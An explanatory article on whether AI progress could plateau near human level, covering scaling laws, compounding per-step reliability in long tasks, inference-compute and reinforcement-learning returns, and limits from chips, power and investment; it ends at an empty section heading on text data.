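# AI plateau scenarios: what happens if scaling stalls near human level and no new architecture arrives

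## What is an AI plateau?

An AI plateau is a period of years in which the best artificial intelligence systems gain little general ability even though developers keep trying to improve them. For more than a decade, developers have improved AI systems mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power. A plateau would follow if this method stopped working before anyone found another. AI research has stalled before, during what researchers call AI winters.

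Whether AI progress will stall again is an open question. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence too thin to rule out either a plateau at about the level of 2025 or machines that broadly surpass people by 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) came to the same view in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the two teams worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

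### How developers build and improve a language model

Most of today's leading systems use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number, called a parameter. The transformer's distinguishing feature is "attention", a mechanism that weighs which other words in a passage matter most for the word being processed. Training adjusts the parameters, and the rules the model follows emerge from this process instead of being written by a programmer.

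In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a very large body of text and have the model predict the next word in each passage. A program compares the prediction with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of words. According to Bengio and colleagues, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model with a broad command of language and facts.

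Developers can scale pretraining by adding parameters, text data or training compute. Hobbs and colleagues cite yearly growth since 2010 of 2.4 times for parameters, 2.6 times for data and more than four times for compute. As these inputs have grown, prediction error has fallen so regularly that researchers have fitted formulas to it, called scaling laws. These formulas describe past training runs and may not hold for future ones.

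The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Good human text is finite, but developers can use more computation to give the model more practice, either by adding problems or by allowing more and longer attempts at each. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, these later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. The method is limited in fields where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Its gains also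 appear to carry over to other fields less well than those of pretraining, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

Developers can also improve results after training, without changing the model's parameters, by letting it use more computation on each task, known as inference compute. Usually the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers; sometimes it produces several answers and another procedure picks one. Bengio and colleagues cite a model named s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially when it had more computing time per question. Unlike training compute, which developers pay for once per model, inference compute adds a cost every time the model is used.

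### Plateaus and their look-alikes

"Little" in the definition is a matter of degree. Suppose the length of task an AI system can handle has been doubling every year and starts to double every two years instead. That is a slowdown, meaning continued progress at a clearly lower rate, and after ten years the tasks will still be 32 times longer. In a plateau, they would hardly be longer at all. A plateau can include some growth, though. In the OECD scenario "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues have task lengths double once and then stop growing.

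A pause is a deliberate halt to training or release. It can look like a plateau from outside because no better model appears, but the developers have stopped trying to build one or are holding one back. Genewein and colleagues list accidents, misuse and public backlash among the possible reasons for a deliberate slowdown.

A fall in investment does not necessarily mean that AI capabilities stop improving. Bengio and colleagues explain that if AI products failed to earn enough, companies might sharply cut spending on scaling, and further gains would then depend more on better algorithms. Progress could slow or plateau, depending on how good those algorithms were. Capabilities could also stall while investment continues. Hobbs and colleagues count a halt in progress as a stall even when policy or departing investors cause it. Their category is therefore wider than a plateau in the strict sense,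 so anyone comparing forecasts has to check which of the two a forecaster means.

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, and it is saturated when the best scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. If every pupil in a class gets 98 out of 100, the teacher can't use the exam to tell the good pupils from the brilliant ones. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) treats saturation as a measurement problem and lists it separately from the limits on data and energy. Bengio and colleagues also warn that many models may have seen benchmark questions in their training data, which raises scores without improving ability. The trend in scores on a single test is therefore poor evidence for or against a plateau.

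### Two ways to reach a plateau

AI progress could plateau because growing inputs bring very little improvement, or because the inputs stop growing when data, power, chips or money run short. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, distinguishes the first possibility, that scaling could "hit a wall", from the second. Epoch AI found no obvious evidence of a wall and considered the shortages surmountable until 2030.

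A shortage of computing power is not quite enough to cause a plateau, because developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a fixed stock of chips could do after one year what would have taken nearly three times as many chips at the start. So the second route leads to a plateau only if algorithms also stop improving, and otherwise it leads to a slowdown. Algorithms could stop improving because researchers need computation to test their ideas, but nobody knows how far algorithmic progress depends on having ever more of it.

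One of these routes can also lead to the other. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that under diminishing returns, each further unit of progress requires more computation than the last, so developers can keep scaling only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling in efficiency. If the doublings come too slowly, costs rise until nobody will pay them, and the inputs stop growing too. The argument is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that AI has no agreed rhythm of doublings comparable to Moore's law for chips. It still matters which problem comes first, because a new power station can relieve an electricity shortage but can't help a model that no longer improves with size.

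### What "no new architecture arrives" requires

Forecasts of a plateau usually assume that no new architecture arrives to restart progress. This condition is too narrow if "architecture" means only the network's wiring plan, because developers can find new sources of progress while keeping the transformer. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, released in 2024, kept the transformer but were trained with rewards for productive step-by-step reasoning and used more computation per answer. Together, these changes gave developers a new way to turn computation into ability at a time when pretraining was their main one.

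Specialists classify reasoning models differently. Hobbs and colleagues list them with the transformer as examples of transformative innovations without which progress could stall. Genewein and colleagues place extra computation at the time of use, which reasoning models use, within the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as novel architectures or optimisation procedures, and call smaller advances "evolutions". They count Mamba as an evolution, although it is a sequence model with a different architecture that doesn't use the transformer's compute-heavy form of attention.

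A better test is how much further computation achieves after the change, however the model is built. A refinement delivers the same ability with less computation. Sparse "mixture of experts" models, for example, use only part of the network on any given word. This makes a computing budget go further, but improvement continues along the old curve from a better starting point. A new architecture, in the sense that matters to a plateau, is a model design or learning method that starts a new curve, on which more computation brings gains that the earlier method could not have delivered at any realistic price. By this test, reasoning models count as a new architecture, Mamba has not yet been shown to qualify, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is now part of the current approach.

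A plateau would last only if nobody replaced the transformer and nobody found another advance comparable to that of 2024. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for their own slower scenarios, since past rates of innovation make it reasonable to expect an advance on the level of the transformer within five years. But that expectation rests on very few cases, and breakthroughs don't come at regular intervals.

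One weakness of the test is that it works best in hindsight. Researchers had already found that models became abruptly better at adding large numbers when a prompt told them to work step by step, but one could easily have seen this as just clever prompting. Genewein and colleagues point out that a shift may become recognisable only at large scale, after someone has paid for the engineering. A plateau could therefore be over for some time before anyone could tell.

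### Human level and the places where progress could stop

The meaning of "human level" depends on which people and which tasks are used for comparison. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the median person's performance across most cognitive tasks. For many purposes that is a low bar, since the median person cannot diagnose a rare disease or audit a bank. The more useful standard is a skilled person's performance on a specified set of tasks. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation, with level 5 meaning human equivalence. Its assessors rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every ability.

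Averages of that kind hide how uneven AI abilities are. A single system can be superhuman at some tasks, human-level at others and subhuman at the rest, a profile the literature often calls "jagged". In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The strongest abilities have improved since then. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, but they still list robust decision-making in interactive environments among the skills that models lack.

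AI progress could stop below human level, leaving systems that do much useful work but rely on skilled people for the tasks they do poorly. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present paradigm will not reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Progress could instead stop near human level, with systems that match skilled people on most of the relevant tasks and exceed them on some. It could also stop well above human level.

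The middle case, a halt at or near human intelligence, depends on whether one means a single AI system or a collective. Genewein and colleagues think such a halt is unlikely, at least for collectives, because computers can copy a system exactly, run it faster and directly share what each copy has learned. They also describe an "abstraction barrier" that might hold a single system near human level, because a model that learns from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Both could be true, in which case each model would be about as able as a skilled person, but an organisation of a million of them would be more able.

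While a plateau lasts, there can be no intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI faster and faster. An explosion requires faster than exponential growth. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes equally long. If instead the first doubling took a year, the second six months, the third three months, and the intervals kept halving, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Real processes run into friction long before that, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off in an S-curve. An explosion could therefore end in a plateau far above human level.

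### The precedent of passenger aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues offer the speed of passenger aircraft as a historical analogue. It rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots (930 kilometres an hour). They cite *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, part of a 1999 study by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Propeller aircraft went from about 100 to 300 knots over 20 years, the first commercial jets cruised at about 450, and most later aircraft, with turbofan engines, cruised at about 500. The panel expected no significant increase in the following 50 years, for reasons of physics and cost.

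Airliner speed fits much of this description. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so additional thrust adds less and less speed, which is the first route to a plateau. Engines also illustrate the test for a new architecture. The jet let airliners reach speeds that propeller airliners had not, whereas the turbofan added only a little more. Aircraft kept improving in other ways, and the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* credits successive engines and airframes with gains in power and fuel efficiency. Demand for flights also kept growing, and it outpaced the technical savings in emissions.

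The analogy is weaker in one respect, because aircraft kept improving in other ways after their speed levelled off. Their range grew from about 5,000 nautical miles to more than 8,000. The IPCC estimates that their fuel efficiency improved by 70 per cent between 1950 and 1997, though Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst (2005) object that this figure leaves out the pre-jet era. An AI plateau means that general ability stays flat, so a closer comparison would be an aircraft industry that had stopped improving almost everything.

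Airlines also faced a known obstacle, the sound barrier, and flying past it was possible but unattractive. Boeing gave up its plans for a large supersonic airliner in the late 1990s, largely because of economics and noise. No one has identified a similar barrier for AI at the level of human ability, which has no special status in the physics of computation. AI systems also already write part of the code used to build their successors, whereas a faster airliner does not help engineers design the next one.

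## Do diminishing returns to scale mean that abilities stop improving?

Each further cut in a language model's prediction error takes more compute than the one before. Researchers have known this since they fitted the first scaling laws, and models have become far more able since then. Whether abilities plateau depends on how much a small cut in error improves performance on a given task. It may barely change the score on a test with a top mark of 100, but it can determine whether a model finishes a job with a thousand steps.

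### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The team estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

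E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is". A loss of 1.69 is about what a predictor would get if it always had to guess among five or six equally likely tokens. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having limited training data. Both shrink as the model and its data grow, but neither reaches zero.

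The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Only the last two numbers can fall with scale, and their sum, the reducible error, is about 0.25. An earlier model, Gopher, used about the same amount of computation, but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a reducible error of 0.30, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks.

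Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens uses compute C of roughly 6ND. To minimise the loss at each compute budget, N should grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Both reducible terms then fall as C^−0.154, where the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the compute leaves about 70 per cent of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. If Chinchilla's successors followed this path, three tenfold increases would take the reducible error from 0.25 to 0.17, then 0.12, then 0.09.

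The law has therefore included diminishing returns from the start. Under the formula, progress never stops completely, because each tenfold increase in scale removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible error. A wall in the strict sense would mean that new models do worse than the formula predicts. The formula does predict a plateau if only one input grows. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have the 0.163 of loss that comes from limited data, which is two-thirds of the original reducible error.

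The exact exponents are less certain than the shape of the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data and disputed the fitted values. Majumdar (2026) gives the corrected exponents as 0.348 and 0.366 in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. With these, halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight bend in their curves as models grew, which makes long extrapolations risky.

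Developers don't always aim for the lowest loss they could get from their training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. The model then predicts text less accurately than it could have for the same training compute, so a disappointing loss may reflect a commercial choice.

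Reaching the floor E would take more than human ability. A model that reached it would predict text as accurately as the preceding text allows, including the next line of a difficult proof whenever only one line could follow. No person can do that across all subjects.

### Why test scores flatten

Loss has no obvious everyday meaning, so forecasters usually convert it into a benchmark score. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to predict the loss from a scaling law and then map it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Even if the loss falls smoothly, the score barely rises at first, then rises steeply, and then flattens near the top.

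In his essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The curve reaches 90 per cent at about 10^25 operations of training compute and levels off near 95 per cent. Shukla concludes that each tenfold increase in compute beyond that point adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. His more detailed figures are about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10^25 operations, 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. He infers that scale alone no longer leads to AGI.

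The fit can't support that conclusion. Shukla anchored the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points can't determine where a curve levels off. He found that other families of curve agreed at high compute, but the ones he names are all designed to level off. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the one for compute is less than half as large. He used a score of 90 per cent on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI, which Claude 4.1 had already roughly reached on his curve.

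Even with perfect data, saturation would flatten the curve. A score of 90 per cent can rise by at most 10 more points, so the gains per tenfold increase in compute have to shrink towards zero. If a model starts with even odds of answering correctly and those odds triple with every tenfold increase, its score goes from 50 per cent to 75, 90, 96 and 99. The odds improve by the same factor each time, but the gain falls from 25 points to about 2. The highest achievable score may also be below 100 per cent. If 5 per cent of the answers in the answer key were wrong, a flawless model would score 95 per cent.

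The same results look different as error rates. On Shukla's curve, going from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy takes 5.6 times the compute and halves the number of wrong answers. Whether that is valuable depends on what the model is for. A student who uses it to check homework may not notice the difference, but a company that wants it to process invoices without supervision needs half as many people to correct its mistakes.

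Earlier forecasts of this kind also missed the gains from better ways of using a model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported estimates that a $100 million model would write working programs about 75 per cent of the time, a $1 billion model 80 per cent and a $1 trillion model only 90 per cent. By the time CSET published these estimates, people had already beaten them by using existing models more inventively.

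None of this proves that ability keeps rising when a score levels off. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite studies of vision and language models in which accuracy stopped improving while the loss still fell. They also cite some tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. A score that levels off at 60 per cent on sound questions is much better evidence of a real limit than one that does so at 95.

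### How small gains add up over long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite of Shukla. It points out that much valuable work consists of many steps, and that a small change in a model's reliability on each step can greatly change its chance of completing them all.

Their calculation starts from two assumptions. Each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. If we want that chance to equal s, the number of steps is

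H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the task can be about 693 steps long for the same chance of success. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a short test, therefore lets the model do a task ten times as long. When per-step reliability is close to 100 per cent, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the task.

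Gains in reliability per step can therefore shrink while the length of tasks a model can complete grows exponentially. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, a model needs a reliability per step of 50, 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 per cent. Someone who looked only at the step scores would see gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 points and might conclude that progress was ending.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more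 turns. The team had at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law, but saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking.

In another test, they named many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied, these results would correspond to about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.8 per cent reliability per step. The difference of 0.04 percentage points per step between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would then produce a fivefold difference in task length. The comparison is rough, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another. The researchers also stress that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

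The argument rebuts Shukla's, but it doesn't mean that longer tasks take little extra compute. Suppose that the error per step fell in proportion to the reducible error in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which nobody has shown. Ten times the compute would then let models complete tasks only 1.4 times as long, and doubling the length would take about 90 times the compute. At the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Hobbs and colleagues cite, each doubling would take more than three years. Sinha and colleagues quote a measured doubling time of seven months for software tasks. If both figures are roughly right, most of the gain on long tasks came from something other than larger pretraining runs, and a plateau would require those other sources to stop producing gains as well.

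### Error floors and errors that breed errors

The calculation depends on the error rate continuing to fall. If some errors always remain, there is a limit to how long a task a model can be expected to complete. The table gives the number of steps a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, first when training can remove all errors and then when an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step always remains.

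| Removable error per step | Steps with no floor | Steps with a floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 7 |
| 1% | 69 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 346 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 630 |
| None | No limit | 693 |

At first the error floor has almost no effect on task length. Once the removable error is smaller than the floor, reducing it further adds very little. Developers could see task length double steadily for years and then stop growing fairly abruptly, so past growth is weak evidence that no floor exists.

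Majumdar offers a theory of where such a floor might come from. He defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt resolves. For an arithmetic problem the ceiling is 100 per cent, because the question determines the answer. A request such as "write a poem my mother would like" leaves out most of what determines the right result, and no model of any size or design can recover information it was never given. Majumdar shows that if every step has at least a probability ε of an unacceptable error, the chance of an acceptable output of L steps is at most e^(−εL). With ε at 0.1 per cent, that limit falls to one half at 693 steps, as in the table.

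The theorem assumes a floor, which is plausible only for some tasks. Majumdar distinguishes uncertainty due to missing information that someone could supply, such as a company's files, from uncertainty about matters of taste, which have no fixed answer. More context removes the first kind. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have no such uncertainty, so his theory sets no ceiling below perfect reliability for them. The benchmark scores he collected are consistent with this. Scores on mathematics tests with exact checkers flatten near the maximum, while scores on most writing tests flatten well below it.

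Ambiguity may explain why scores on some tasks stop rising, but it gives no reason for AI to stop where people do. A human ghostwriter given the same brief about the same mother faces the same ceiling, because she lacks the same information. The ceiling also limits only how closely an output can match the one that was wanted, and a poem can miss that target and still be very good.

Real errors are also not independent. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, each step became less reliable as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the record of the model's earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. Even when the record had no errors, most models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone causes some of the decline. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse they did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length over 100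 turns but remained sensitive to their own mistakes. This sensitivity probably arises because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

If the first error already ruins the task, it makes no difference whether that error makes later ones more likely. It does matter in ordinary work, where a person can usually recover from a slip but a model that has started making errors may not. In either case, it matters whether the error rate rises as the task gets longer. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of steps already taken, a tenfold cut in errors would let a model complete tasks only about 3.2 times as long (the square root of ten), instead of ten times as long.

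Majumdar expects such errors to spread less in code than in poetry, because a mistake in a program often affects only the lines around it. His theorem is weaker than this. It sets a maximum rate at which success can fall as length increases for tasks like code, and a minimum rate for tasks like poetry. Both bounds are exponential with unspecified constants, so the theorem allows success to fall just as fast for code as for poetry.

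The practical remedy for errors in long tasks is to check the work along the way. If a model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps, but a test suite catches nine in ten of those errors in time for the model to fix them, errors remain on only 0.1 per cent of steps. The model then has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an uncorrected error, up from 69. Programs, proofs and calculations can be checked this way, but a reader can hardly judge the opening of a novel before knowing how it ends. Abilities could therefore plateau in some kinds of work and not in others.

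### More computation per answer

Returns to inference compute follow a different pattern from the returns to training compute discussed so far. Other researchers had found in experiments that accuracy rises by about the same number of points each time inference compute grows tenfold, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive this pattern from their theory. The gain per unit of compute therefore falls by a factor of ten with each tenfold increase.

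The broadest recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. They tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4). When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older part with a summary, and the model could submit answers repeatedly. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the token budget.

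| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
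| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving at the budget limit on TerminalBench, where returns look exhausted only because the budget grew so little. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large barely improved scores. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because the team used only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

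Newer models also made better use of the extra budget. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and the original GPT-5 levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. A limit found in one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, with the tools for all four available at once. They then made some of the models keep working until they had used a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and sometimes it fell from the start. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last statistically significant gain came at 112,000 tokens. Models often found a correct answer early and lost it later. The team examined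 two curves and found that regular summaries, or advice from GPT-5 as a stronger reviewer, changed their level but not their general shape.

The two studies conflict less than it seems. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best submission so far, so their curves can't fall. Li and colleagues made models continue even if they already had a right answer, which they could then replace with a wrong one. The first method is closer to measuring what a model can achieve when something reliable checks its work, while the second is closer to measuring what a user gets without such a check. McFadyen and colleagues also included newer models and much larger budgets.

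Li and colleagues found that results also depended on checking when a model made several separate attempts. With four attempts instead of one, the share of tasks with at least one correct solution rose by about half. If attempts failed independently, a model that solves 40 per cent of tasks at the first try would have solved 87 per cent after four, more than twice as many. The smaller rise means that failures cluster on the same tasks. Even when one of the attempts was right, the models often picked a wrong one. GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models did when judging their own attempts.

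Outside feedback can close part of this gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. As with long tasks, extra inference compute therefore brings the best returns where a program or a person can tell good work from bad.

### Reinforcement learning

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because this stage of training rewards success at a task instead of accurate text prediction. The returns to reinforcement learning could plausibly be better or worse than those to pretraining.

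Reinforcement learning gives a model much less feedback per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning on a checkable task, it may write 10,000 tokens and then be marked only right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each result provides about a hundredth of a bit on average, because failure was nearly certain. The model learns nothing from a task it never solves. Longer tasks make this worse because each result takes more computation. Developers can reduce the problem by marking intermediate steps or choosing tasks of medium difficulty, but both require extra work and good checkers.

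On the other hand, the little feedback there is concerns exactly what developers want to improve. Sinha and colleagues found that when Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, their own earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Increasing model size alone had not achieved this. In the test of adding many numbers at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six steps when it answered directly, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The comparison combines the effect of training with that of the extra tokens R1 writes, so it doesn't show how much each unit of training compute improves performance. Sinha and colleagues call for research into how the length of tasks scales.

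The early gains from reinforcement learning were also unusually cheap. When reinforcement learning accounts for 1 per cent of a training budget, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only about double the total cost, but this can happen only once. When it costs as much as pretraining, which Genewein and colleagues say is roughly the case now, another tenfold increase requires a budget at least five times as large. Improvements would then come more slowly even if each tenfold increase still brought the same gain.

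## When could compute, data, power and money stop growing?

To scale their models another tenfold, developers need enough chips, electricity, training data and money. Spending and chip sales were still growing fast in late 2026. The earliest estimated limits fall between 2027 and about 2031, and most of them would slow growth without ending it.

### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. Its report for Google DeepMind, *AI in 2030*, extends a similar trend to the end of the decade, when the largest training runs would take about 10^29 operations, a thousand times as many as in 2025. One such run would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years.

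Part of the growth in training compute will probably end soon. Developers have used more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to the longer runs. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029.

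If training runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4). The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* gets almost the same figure from hardware, because the largest training systems became about 160 times as fast in four years, or 3.55 times a year. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the organisation's head of data, gave a lower estimate of 2.5 to 3 times a year for the remaining growth. She added that developers could keep up the old pace for a couple of years by using whole clusters for a single run.

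The size of the AI industry sets a later limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because they used only about 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation. Starting from 20 per cent, their share would reach about 80 per cent within five years if these growth rates continued. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calls its estimates of the companies' compute more tentative than its usual work.

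### Chips and memory

In 2023, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. *AI in 2030* projected that installed capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, but it tripled in 2025.

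High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, made up 63 per cent of chip component costs by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The increase could mean that memory is scarce, or just that each chip contains more of it, so we can't tell from the increase when a shortage might come.

Construction time may limit growth more than any single component. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) compares the delays at different levels of investment. A developer can rent chips worth up to $30 million almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between plan and product, so investors who want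 to see returns before committing more money have to wait longer at every step. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected the growing delays to push that date to around 2035.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large, and so far spending has sped up instead. The forecast started from growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The forecast could still prove right, because the longest delays begin at a level of investment that no developer has reached.

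In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that 20 million to 400 million chips would be available for training in 2030, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Even the low figure would be enough for a training run of 10^29 operations.

### Electricity

The power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 2.1-fold a year. It exceeded 100 megawatts in 2025 and would reach about 10 gigawatts in 2030, which only the largest power stations can supply. Epoch AI thinks electricity is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and developers can probably solve the problem after that. But its full report accepts that runs above a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030.

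Data centres have kept pace with this trend. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the doubling continued, the record would go from about 1 gigawatt to 10 gigawatts in less than three years. The record for computing power has doubled faster, every seven months by Epoch AI's count, because newer chips do more work per watt.

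Epoch AI projects that AI will account for only 1 to 2.5 per cent of global electricity demand in 2030, so the world as a whole could supply enough. But developers lack suitable sites with large grid connections and permits, and a very large power station takes two to three years to build. They can work around the grid with solar panels and batteries or their own gas turbines, and they can split a training run between several sites. Power shortages are therefore more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to set a fixed limit on AI's electricity use.

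### Text and synthetic data

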